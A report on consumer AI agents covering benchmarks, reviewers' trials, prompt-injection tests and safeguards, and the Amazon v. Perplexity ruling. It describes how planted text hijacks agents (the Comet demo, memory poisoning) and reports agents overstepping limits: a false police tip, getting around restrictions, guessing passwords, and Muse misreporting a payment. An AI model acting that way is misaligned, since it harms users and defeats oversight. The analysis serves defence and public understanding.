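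Top scores now leave little room for improvement, so developers have moved to a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 46.7% with a limit of 150 steps. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6% on the part of the test that works offline. The settings differ, so the newer model may not account for the whole improvement.

These are partial scores, which give credit for the parts of a task that an agent gets right. Strict scores, which give credit only if the agent gets everything right, are much lower. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% but a strict score of 41.7%, according to Steel.dev, which compiles results reported by developers. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% but a strict score of 28.25%.

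The strict score is closer to what a consumer cares about. A trip with the right flight and a hotel in the wrong town might earn half the points on the partial score, but the traveller would still have to rebook the hotel. OpenAI's finance chief writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that "the result that matters is the completed task" for customers (Friar, 2026), yet OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives only the partial score.

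### Everyday requests

EverydayBench is closer than OSWorld to what people might ask of a consumer agent. Its 77 tasks use the live web and cover shopping, travel, food, education, health and several kinds of work. In one task, the agent must find a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. In another, it must search public listings for studio flats and recommend one to three within the user's limits for monthly rent and moving costs.

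Many different bags or flats could be right, so Huang and colleagues wrote an average of 7.6 success criteria for each request instead of using a fixed answer. A program recalculates the costs and checks the format, and an AI model checks whether each flat's own listing supports the rent and date given. An AI judge then scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. The work passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part scores below 3. The judge agreed with two human markers almost as closely as the markers agreed with each other.

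Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, tied for first place, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (55%). The table compares Opus with GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI's Dots agents are based on.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best of 23 set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look something up | 16 | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Compare and choose | 25 | 48% | 36% | 48% |
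| Make a plan | 12 | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Analyse or audit | 11 | 55% | 36% | 55% |
| Produce a custom file or tool | 13 | 69% | 77% | 77% |
| All tasks | 77 | 55% | 49% | 55% |

The four-task difference between the two models could be due to chance, and so could most of the differences within a single task type. But no set-up passed more than half of the comparison tasks, the type closest to shopping.

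The standard is stricter than the one some users would apply. Huang and colleagues analysed the mistakes of four high-scoring set-ups and found that 72% of the parts that lost points still scored 4 out of 5. A common fault was adding a plausible detail that the cited page didn't contain. Someone who wants a decent bag may not notice or care about that.

In other ways, the test is easier than real life. The agents only had to deliver recommendations, plans and files, not complete a checkout. If a run timed out or crashed, the researchers repeated it until one finished. They ran the models in tools designed for programmers, such as Claude Code and Codex. Consumer products built on the same models could do better or worse, because the surrounding software strongly affects results. One OpenAI model passed 32% of the tasks in Codex but only 13% in another company's tool.

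Good answers also go out of date. When the judge marked the same work again 20 days later, the average score had fallen from 69% to 63% because prices, availability and other details on the web had changed. A list of flats would likewise be less accurate if the user read it three weeks late.

### What happened when reviewers tried the products

Journalists' trials include the logins and payment pages that benchmarks mostly leave out. Each trial covers only a few errands, usually attempted once, and reviewers may choose errands that make a good story. These trials can show where an agent stops, but not how often it fails.

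Agents did best with email. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) found that Google's agent worked perfectly with Google's own services. Singh had long used it to draft and answer everyday messages and to watch for ones that were due. Meta's agent, Muse, sorted one writer's cluttered inbox into a daily digest of important messages, according to *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (The News International, 2026). Both agents could reach the mailbox through a connector.

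Simple orders also went fairly well. Singh asked Gemini to compare Uber rides to the airport and say whether the prices were unusually high. It listed the options and confirmed there was no surcharge for high demand. It also added groceries to a basket and repeated an old coffee order, though both took some back-and-forth. It left payment to the user.

Travel booking went worse. Wright (2026), in *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel*, estimated that comparing flights on Expedia and getting to the checkout would take about 20 minutes by hand. With Muse, it took a long, disorganised conversation in which Wright had to scroll back a lot to find earlier options. United Airlines doesn't allow agents on its website, and the site rejected the login even when Wright took over Muse's browser to log in by hand. Wright eventually did the job without Muse.

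A reporter for The Information had a more expensive problem when using Muse to book a two-night stay at a Marriott hotel in California. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card hadn't been charged, but the charge had gone through. Muse had also booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one room to save the reporter a further $408 plus taxes and fees. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written French summary of the original article.

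In the trial described by The News International, Muse often got stuck on forms at the last step. A Google login blocked a school sign-up form, and a payment page timed out during a membership renewal. Muse collected the writer's date of birth and part of a Social Security number to book a medical check-up, but it couldn't get past an insurance check, so the writer didn't get an appointment.

Wright also tried using Muse to claim refunds for delayed flights. Muse wrote polite, firm emails, but one draft included a note that the airlines don't accept refund requests by email, so Wright had to paste the text into forms on their websites. The drafts still saved some writing, so a pass-or-fail score would understate their value.

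Other reviewers were much happier with Muse. Eli Tan of The New York Times used it for dozens of tasks, including grocery orders, and called it the most useful AI app he had ever used, according to The Week's *Muse* (2026). Muse phoned his dental insurer, answered a security question and waited on hold before putting him through. Calls like this are weaker evidence of the AI's ability than they seem, because contractors placed some of Muse's calls (Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*), and a customer can't necessarily tell whether the AI or a contractor made a successful call.

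The reviews probably disagree largely because they tested different tasks. Tom's Guide's favourable *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts* includes tasks that don't require a purchase or a difficult login. In TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000*, the reviewer set a more ambitious goal and saved $35.

Dots stumbled during OpenAI's live demonstration, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026). Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Dots* using it more and more in the days after launch and liking how gradually it asked for access to other tools. But Voorhees mostly gave it computer work, such as managing projects and scripts, so the review does little to predict whether Dots can book a hotel.

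### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *rⁿ*, so the risk of an error grows quickly with the length of the task. The earlier calculation for a ten-step task shows this.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

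A small improvement per step therefore makes a large difference over a whole task. In a 30-step task, raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% increases the success rate of the whole task from 21% to 74%. This may partly explain why agents went from failing most computer tasks to completing most of them in under two years.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't make another more likely. In practice, errors cluster on difficult websites. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all sites but gets only 90% of steps right on the other half. It averages 95% per step, but completes about 52% of 30-step tasks instead of the 21% the formula gives. Almost all of its successes are on the easy sites, so a user whose airline has a difficult site gets little benefit from the higher completion rate, and trying again is unlikely to help.

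The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, but agents do recover, for example by correcting a wrong date before they move on. If an agent repairs a share *c* of its errors, its reliability per step rises to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). An agent that is right on 95% of steps and repairs four out of five errors finishes 74% of 30-step tasks, the same share as an agent that is right on 99% of steps and repairs none.

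Extra work by the agent takes time, though. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol at five effort levels, which control how much the model reasons. Between the lowest and the highest, its pass rate rose from 30% to 45%, while the average time per task rose from about two minutes to nearly nine. Two of the levels had slightly lower pass rates than the level below them.

Recovery also depends on being able to undo the step, so an agent has to check an email before sending it.

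### Why a high score may not satisfy a consumer

Benchmark tasks state most of what the user wants, but people leave a lot unsaid. Huang and colleagues included some unstated needs that a user would reasonably expect an agent to recognise. In one task, a user wants to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and asks for a quick check of the market. The plan fails if local rules don't allow such rentals, however good the market is. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property had to be legally eligible but didn't look up the rules.

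Agents also don't always pass on what they learn. In the four high-scoring set-ups, the agent had come across the relevant information in more than half of the cases where it overlooked an unstated need, but had left it out of the result or mentioned it where the user was unlikely to see it. A better search wouldn't fix these failures. Personal taste is even harder to test, because two people can make the same request and want different hotels.

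Agents can also fail to meet preferences that users state. Wright asked Muse for a reasonably priced restaurant in Manhattan. Muse booked a table and added it to the calendar, but when Wright opened the menu, the prices were well above the budget. A script that checked only for a reservation would have marked the task as correct.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is fast enough for a user who leaves a job running overnight, but not for one who wants a restaurant table the same evening. Wright gave up on the restaurant search and walked into a familiar place instead, partly out of irritation with Muse's slow replies.

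A completion rate also counts all failures equally. Two agents could each complete 95% of their tasks, but one might fail by stopping at a login page and the other by buying the wrong ticket. Most people would be much more reluctant to give the second agent a credit card.

Some failures can't be put right with money. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports a YouTuber's claim that Muse ruined a sale and gave out his home address without permission, and that a stranger then turned up. OpenAI tested how often agents cause unintended harm while operating a computer, using tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. The rate was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates should be lower on ordinary errands, and the newest model clearly causes harm less often than its predecessor. But even one such error in a thousand errands would affect many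 people if millions used an agent every week.

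## What security tests and incidents show about the risk to users

The failures described so far were mostly the agent's own mistakes, but a stranger can also mislead an agent into doing harm. Security researchers have shown that this works against real products, and at least one AI company publishes detailed figures on how often such attacks succeed. Recorded losses to consumers are still rare.

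### Why an agent can mistake text for an instruction

A mail program displays a message without carrying out instructions in it. The AI model inside an agent has no such fixed boundary, because the user's request, the company's rules and the email all reach it as text or pictures of text. The model learns in training to follow the user and treat web pages only as information, but this can fail, and prompt injection works when the model follows instructions in a page or email instead.

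The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, reports on the model's abilities and risks. It gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden instructions to send recent internal messages to an outsider.

An agent is most vulnerable to attack when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination "the lethal trifecta", according to the security company Sophos. Arranging the wedding trip described earlier involves all three, because the agent searches the mailbox, reads hotel websites and sends an email.

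Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated the problem on Perplexity's Comet in 2025. According to Vardanyan, the user only asked Comet to summarise a page, but invisible text made the agent go to other sites, where it could fetch a one-time password from the user's email or open a banking portal. Browsers normally stop a page in one tab from reading the mail in another, but an agent signed in to both can carry information across because it acts with the user's permissions.

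Text planted on a public page can affect any agent that reads it, so an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Email also lets an attacker target a particular person, who doesn't have to visit a page to receive the message. An agent that sorts the inbox every morning may read the message before that person does.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

For its browser test, Anthropic built 129 simulated environments and put attacks by professional testers in each. The attacker had ten attempts per environment, the agent always saw the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic ran each model without safeguards and then with its strongest set, auto mode. Auto mode combines probes, which look for planted instructions in what the agent reads, with a separate program that blocks dangerous actions.

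| Model, with extended reasoning | Attacks that worked without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 when both ran without safeguards, but the difference disappeared with auto mode.

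Opus 5's 3.7% attack success rate without safeguards is an average across 129 test environments. The attacker never succeeded in 118 of them, but more than 40% of attempts succeeded in the other 11. A user whose task resembles one of those 11 would face a much higher risk than the average.

Some customers fall between the two columns. Anthropic's Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards, but not everyone uses auto mode. Anthropic did not test the probes alone in the browser. In a separate test, where agents operated a whole desktop, the probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%. Much of the protection in the browser may therefore come from the program that blocks actions.

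The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result of zero successful attacks with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true because a model that resists every attack in one test may still fall for an unfamiliar kind, as Anthropic itself warns.

Anthropic also compared its models with those of other companies, using a test that the security firm Gray Swan created with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. In each of the test's 28 scenarios, an attacker tries to cause harm, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment. The test uses 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

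| Model | Attacker succeeds in one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark, from Meta | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI | – | 43.9% |

Anthropic's comparison tested Muse Spark, the model behind Meta's agent, Muse, rather than the agent itself. Anthropic published it before Muse launched, and the finished product adds Sentinel, a program that checks Muse's actions. Anthropic's models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to developers, possibly with extra safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in a test that its own models win, but outsiders helped build the test and find the attacks, which makes the result more credible.

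Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured figure is 20%. As in the browser test, attacks seem to fail almost every time in some situations and succeed repeatedly in others.

Progress during 2026 was fast. In February, an attacker with 200 attempts broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of desktop scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them, according to VentureBeat. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. Anthropic's July test also used 14 desktop scenarios with 200 attempts at each, and Opus 5 failed in one, with or without probes. The scenarios were probably the same, and if so, most of the weaknesses disappeared in five months.

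Browser results from late 2025 were worse, even with protection. Anthropic reported that new safeguards cut the rate of successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that Gray Swan's attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try and 63% of the time within a hundred tries. The tests used different attackers, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

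Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for email, the task for which consumer agents otherwise look most promising. Newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have also come out since July.

### From a low rate to a number of victims

A success rate describes one attack on one agent. The number of people affected also depends on how many agents read the planted text:

people affected = agents that read it × success rate

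If an attacker sent one email to four million people, roughly the number who used Muse in its fourth week, and every recipient's agent read it, a 3.7% success rate would mean 148,000 successful attacks. At 0.08%, the rate for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, there would be 3,200.

Auto mode let through none of about 1,290 attempts per model setting, but the true success rate could be above zero. If it were 0.23%, a test of that size would still show no successes about 5% of the time (0.9977¹²⁹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't confidently rule out that rate, which would mean about 9,000 victims in this example. The real uncertainty is larger because each group of ten attempts shared an environment, so the attempts weren't fully independent.

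This example is deliberately pessimistic. Spam filters would stop many copies of the message, and some recipients wouldn't ask an agent to read it. Products also run on different models, so the same text wouldn't work equally well on all of them. The attackers in Anthropic's tests could practise on the same scenarios, while a criminal usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks discovery with each attempt.

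A 0.23% chance is about 1 in 430 each time the agent encounters an attack. Someone whose agent encounters one attack a year might accept that risk in return for having it deal with the phone company. Vardanyan argues that even 1% is unacceptable when an agent has full access to banking and email. Whether the risk is acceptable depends partly on how often agents encounter attacks, which these tests can't show because every trial includes one. It also depends on what a hijacked agent can do. If it can only label messages, the harm is minor, but if it can forward a password-reset email, it could let an attacker take over the user's account.

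Vardanyan, who sells a browser agent and recommends specialised agents over general ones, has a commercial interest in the argument. The point about scale still holds, because a company with millions of users has to plan for some successful attacks even if the success rate is low enough to look excellent in a test.

### Reported flaws and recorded losses

In October 2025, days after OpenAI released its Atlas browser, the security company LayerX reported a flaw it called "Tainted Memories". According to LayerX, if someone logged in to ChatGPT clicked a malicious link, the linked page could add hidden instructions to ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user for later conversations.

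Instructions planted in an agent's memory could do more lasting damage than instructions planted on a web page. The agent usually leaves the page when the task ends, but LayerX said instructions in memory could persist across sessions and carry over to the user's other devices. LayerX also criticised Atlas's protection against phishing, in which a fake page or message tricks people into giving up information.

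OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the attack, didn't believe Atlas was vulnerable to it, and had seen no evidence of real attempts to use it. LayerX had an interest in publicity and OpenAI in protecting a new product, and the public statements don't settle who was right. Atlas has since closed, but other agents, including Muse, also remember what users tell them.

Publicly documented cases of a consumer losing money through prompt injection are hard to find, much harder than demonstrations like these. Axios reports one real loss by Summer Yue, who works at Meta and wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. There was apparently no attacker, and the same seems true of the double hotel booking and the disclosed home address described earlier.

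Recorded losses may understate the risk. Consumer agents had few users until recently, so criminals may earn more by deceiving people directly. Some victims may also not know what happened. In the kind of attack Sophos describes, the agent acts with the user's permissions and the user never sees the planted text, so the theft of an account could look like the result of a leaked password. For now, the evidence for the fear of scammers that people report in surveys comes more from tests than from recorded losses.

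### Harmful actions without an attacker

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models. They took place during tests and the company's own internal use, and no consumer's agent was involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
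- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

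Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, give personal details, buy things or send anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A consumer who tells an agent "don't buy anything" leaves similar gaps. The agent might still accept a free trial that later starts charging, or send a hotel an enquiry that the hotel treats as a booking.

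Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found the tip in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A spam filter had caught the police notification, so nobody investigated the tip. The police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Another case is less well documented. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the site failed to load. If so, the agents should have stopped instead of continuing on the real site. According to Cross, the White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such behaviour immediately.

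Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". It briefed the White House, notified the agencies and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

These cases can't show how often a consumer agent would do the same. Few people would send an unsupervised agent to random websites and let it choose its own tasks, and most consumer products ask before submitting a form. The long delay before anyone noticed is more relevant to consumers. Anthropic keeps detailed logs and employs people to read them, yet it took more than two months. A person at home would probably learn of such a message only if somebody replied.

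The system card for Opus 5 describes a case closer to daily use, in which an early version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service during a test. It tried to get back in by guessing common passwords, and eventually found another way in that somebody had left open. Consumer agents often encounter login pages, and should hand over to the user if they don't have permission to sign in. Anthropic found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses, but a single errand can involve dozens of responses.

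### What the safeguards cost in convenience

No company can promise that its model will never follow a planted instruction, so most safeguards limit what a misled or mistaken agent can do.

Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine, simulated by software in a data centre. Meta (2026) says that no other person's agent can reach it. The virtual machine also keeps Muse away from the user's own computer, so Muse couldn't delete files from a laptop as Yue's agent did. It doesn't protect the accounts that the user has connected, because the agent needs access to them to work. Like any agent in the cloud, Muse also requires extra sign-ins.

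Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it, and a Meta representative told SiliconANGLE that Muse can't override it. An attacker therefore has to get past both systems. If each misses one attack in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets through. If they miss the same attacks, as many as one in ten could. Meta hasn't published a figure comparable to Anthropic's, but it pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. Newman and Zeff report in WIRED that it offers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

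Adding a second agent as a guard causes delays and false alarms. A guard strict enough to stop every suspicious action will also hold up some legitimate ones, such as a payment to a small hotel the user has never dealt with. Anthropic's browser test measured only attacks, so its result of zero doesn't show how many harmless actions auto mode would have blocked.

Another safeguard is to restrict which sites and tools the agent can use. Sophos describes the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that an agent should do at most two of three things: read text from untrusted sources, access sensitive systems, and change something in the outside world.

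An agent that reads the inbox and writes a private summary follows the rule if it can't send anything out. An agent that compares hotels and books a room also follows it if it has no access to the mailbox, but users then have to copy the dates from the invitation and write to the hosts themselves. An agent that handles the whole wedding errand has to break the rule, and Sophos acknowledges that the abilities people most want push agents towards breaking it.

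Google's restriction to sites relevant to the task is looser and so less of a nuisance, but somebody has to decide which sites are relevant. Vardanyan prefers limits enforced by ordinary program code, such as a fixed list of permitted sites, because text on a page can't override them. A fixed list works well for someone who always orders groceries from the same shop, but badly for a traveller looking for an inn whose site the agent has never visited.

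The last safeguard is the user's approval before the agent sends or pays, and it is often the only one the user notices. It can stop a bad email whether the cause is an attacker, a misunderstanding or a guess. But it accounts for three of the six interruptions in the wedding example, and it protects only people who read the request, which many don't. Approval only before payment also comes too late if the agent has already typed private information into a stranger's web form. Google's rule that users also approve form submissions helps with this, but it means more questions for the user.

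Some protections barely inconvenience the user. Because Muse never sees stored passwords, a planted instruction can't make it reveal them. Link's single-use card numbers keep a dishonest shop from charging the real card later. Neither protection stops the agent from making a bad purchase through the proper channel.

### What the companies store and for how long

An agent with a connector doesn't need a full copy of the mailbox, because it can search the mail provider's records whenever it has a task. But whatever it reads may end up in the conversation, in a log of its actions or in its long-term memory. These are stored separately, and a company can keep each for a different length of time.

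Meta stores the data and login details for connected services on the user's virtual machine. Muse also keeps a complete record of what it has done and plans to do, which helps users check for mistakes but is also sensitive. Users can disconnect a service at any time. They can also tell Muse to forget specific things, but they have to know what it has stored.

Meta's launch announcement gives no deadline for deleting mailbox data and doesn't specify whether disconnecting a mailbox erases the data Muse has already taken from it.

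By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, according to Axios, though users can turn this off. The company says users can keep their interactions out of model training, and that Muse doesn't share conversations or stored data with Meta's advertising systems. It isn't clear from the announcement whether an "interaction" includes the text of an email that Muse reads to answer a question.

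According to SiliconANGLE, Meta vice-president David Singleton told WIRED that staff could technically look inside a user's machine, though company policy forbids it. Meta announced a confidential version for late 2026, in which only the user holds the key to the encrypted data. That would protect the data from Meta employees but not from an agent misled by a planted email, because the agent must still be able to read the data. It would presumably make it harder for Meta's support staff to find out what went wrong with a booking.

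OpenAI was more specific about Atlas. At launch, it said it would keep "browser memories", the facts it drew from the sites a user visited, on its servers for 30 days. Later it said it deleted a page's original content as soon as it had summarized the page, and the summary within seven days. It used browsing content for training only if the user opted in. These rules covered web pages in a product that no longer exists, so they don't show how long OpenAI keeps email that its current agents read.

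Privacy settings also cover only the person who chooses them. A mailbox contains messages from relatives, doctors and colleagues, who never agreed to let an agent read what they wrote and usually cannot tell that one does.

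## What cases from websites, shops and courts show about access and liability

Users can give an agent access to their own mailbox, but shops and airlines decide whether it can use their websites. Amazon has blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and has spent a year in court trying to keep out Perplexity's browser, Comet. If many sites do the same, even an agent that never makes a mistake will be unable to finish some errands.

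### Why a site may refuse an agent

Online shops earn part of their money from people looking at the page. Someone who searches Amazon for a phone charger first sees chargers whose sellers have paid for the position, and may also buy a cable they hadn't planned to. An agent can order only the charger that fits the request. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's real reason for objecting to Comet might be the tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue it could lose. Agents would have to do much of the shopping on Amazon to cause a loss that large, and so far fewer than 10% of American adults use them.

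Amazon could also lose its direct contact with customers. Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through AI agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the "front door" of the internet, not just its back end. If people start their shopping with Muse instead, Meta can influence which shop gets the order, and Amazon becomes one supplier among several.

Fraud is a more general worry. *FP-Agent*, the study that tested agents on purpose-built pages, notes that criminals can use the same technology to try stolen passwords on many accounts or to buy up tickets for resale. A shop that sees an automated visitor can't easily tell whether an honest customer sent it.

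Server load is probably the weakest reason to refuse a consumer's agent. AI bots made up 8.7% of web page traffic in 2025, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare cited in *FP-Agent*, but that share includes programs that copy whole sites to train AI models. An agent comparing forty hotels opens more pages than most people would, but one ordering a charger may open fewer.

Amazon cites security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. It also has its own agents to protect. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that, besides its shopping chatbot, Rufus, Amazon is testing "Buy for Me", an agent that completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app.

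### The argument that an agent is only a tool

Perplexity responds that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. People may already shop with any browser, and a browser can fill in their address and card details. On this view, a browser that also clicks the buttons is a more capable version of the same tool.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the browser maker Mozilla and others in supporting Perplexity in court. They argued that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would undermine competition (EFF, 2026). Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

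Amazon instead compares agents to food delivery apps, which also place orders for customers but do so openly, and restaurants can decline to take part. This comparison seems to fit better when an agent runs on its maker's computers, keeps the user's login and chooses the shop. An agent that runs in the user's own browser is close to a tool.

Even where the tool argument fits well, a customer's permission doesn't oblige a shop to serve whoever or whatever the customer sends. Agents could identify themselves as a compromise, but this would make them much easier to block.

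### How well sites can recognise agents

*FP-Agent* tested seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made a total of 1,000 attempts across the flight, shopping and forum tasks. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers.

The test pages recorded each visitor's set-up, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A program then learned to identify the visitor as one of the seven agents or as a person. The table gives the program's F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The score for a type of visitor falls when the program misses visitors of that type or wrongly includes others.

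| Evidence | Tasks the program had learned from | A task it hadn't seen |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up only | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

Mouse movement was the clearest sign that an agent was at work. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the spot it clicked, whereas a person's pointer moves across the page in curves. Atlas, ChatGPT agent and Comet pasted whole phrases into text boxes. Manus typed one key at a time, but with little more than a thousandth of a second between keys.

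The near-perfect scores overstate how well the program would work in a real shop. It only had to distinguish seven known agents from one another and from a group of students, whose computers differed from the few that ran the agents. A new agent might not resemble any of the seven. Developers could also disguise their agents with curved mouse movements and slower typing, although this would strengthen the complaint that the agents are hiding.

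The tools many small sites rely on did much worse. When the researchers switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably recognised it because it identified itself. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent sign its requests with a code that is hard to forge. This prevents other bots from posing as an honest agent, but agents can choose not to sign their requests.

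A site that blocks agents too aggressively also turns away people. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 99% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would block 9,900 agents and 9,900 human customers. In a test with equal numbers of agents and people, 99% of the visitors the detector blocked would be agents, but at this shop only half are. As more people use agents, humans make up a smaller share of the visitors blocked, but the shop can also afford to refuse fewer sales.

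### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon first asked Perplexity to keep its shopping agents out of the store in about late 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, Perplexity agreed, then started sending them again when it released Comet. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity got round the barrier within 24 hours by updating Comet, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

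On 31 October, after more requests, Amazon sent Perplexity a *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that accused it of breaking federal and Californian hacking laws. Amazon sued a few days later. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon compared Comet to a trespasser who uses "code rather than a lockpick", and Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

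On 9 March 2026, Amazon won an order from federal judge Maxine Chesney barring Perplexity from using Comet's agent to make purchases on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026)). The order focused on the site's password-protected account areas (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold just before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

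On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how hacking law applies to AI agents.

The law in question, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon had shown enough loss, but the judges concluded it probably couldn't show Perplexity had accessed its computers, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

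They reached this conclusion by following the data:

1. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests the page from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as where to click.
4. Comet carries out the instructions on the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, using Comet as a tool. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

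Amazon had relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, which had accessed Facebook accounts with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The judges found that case too different to settle this one. They also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

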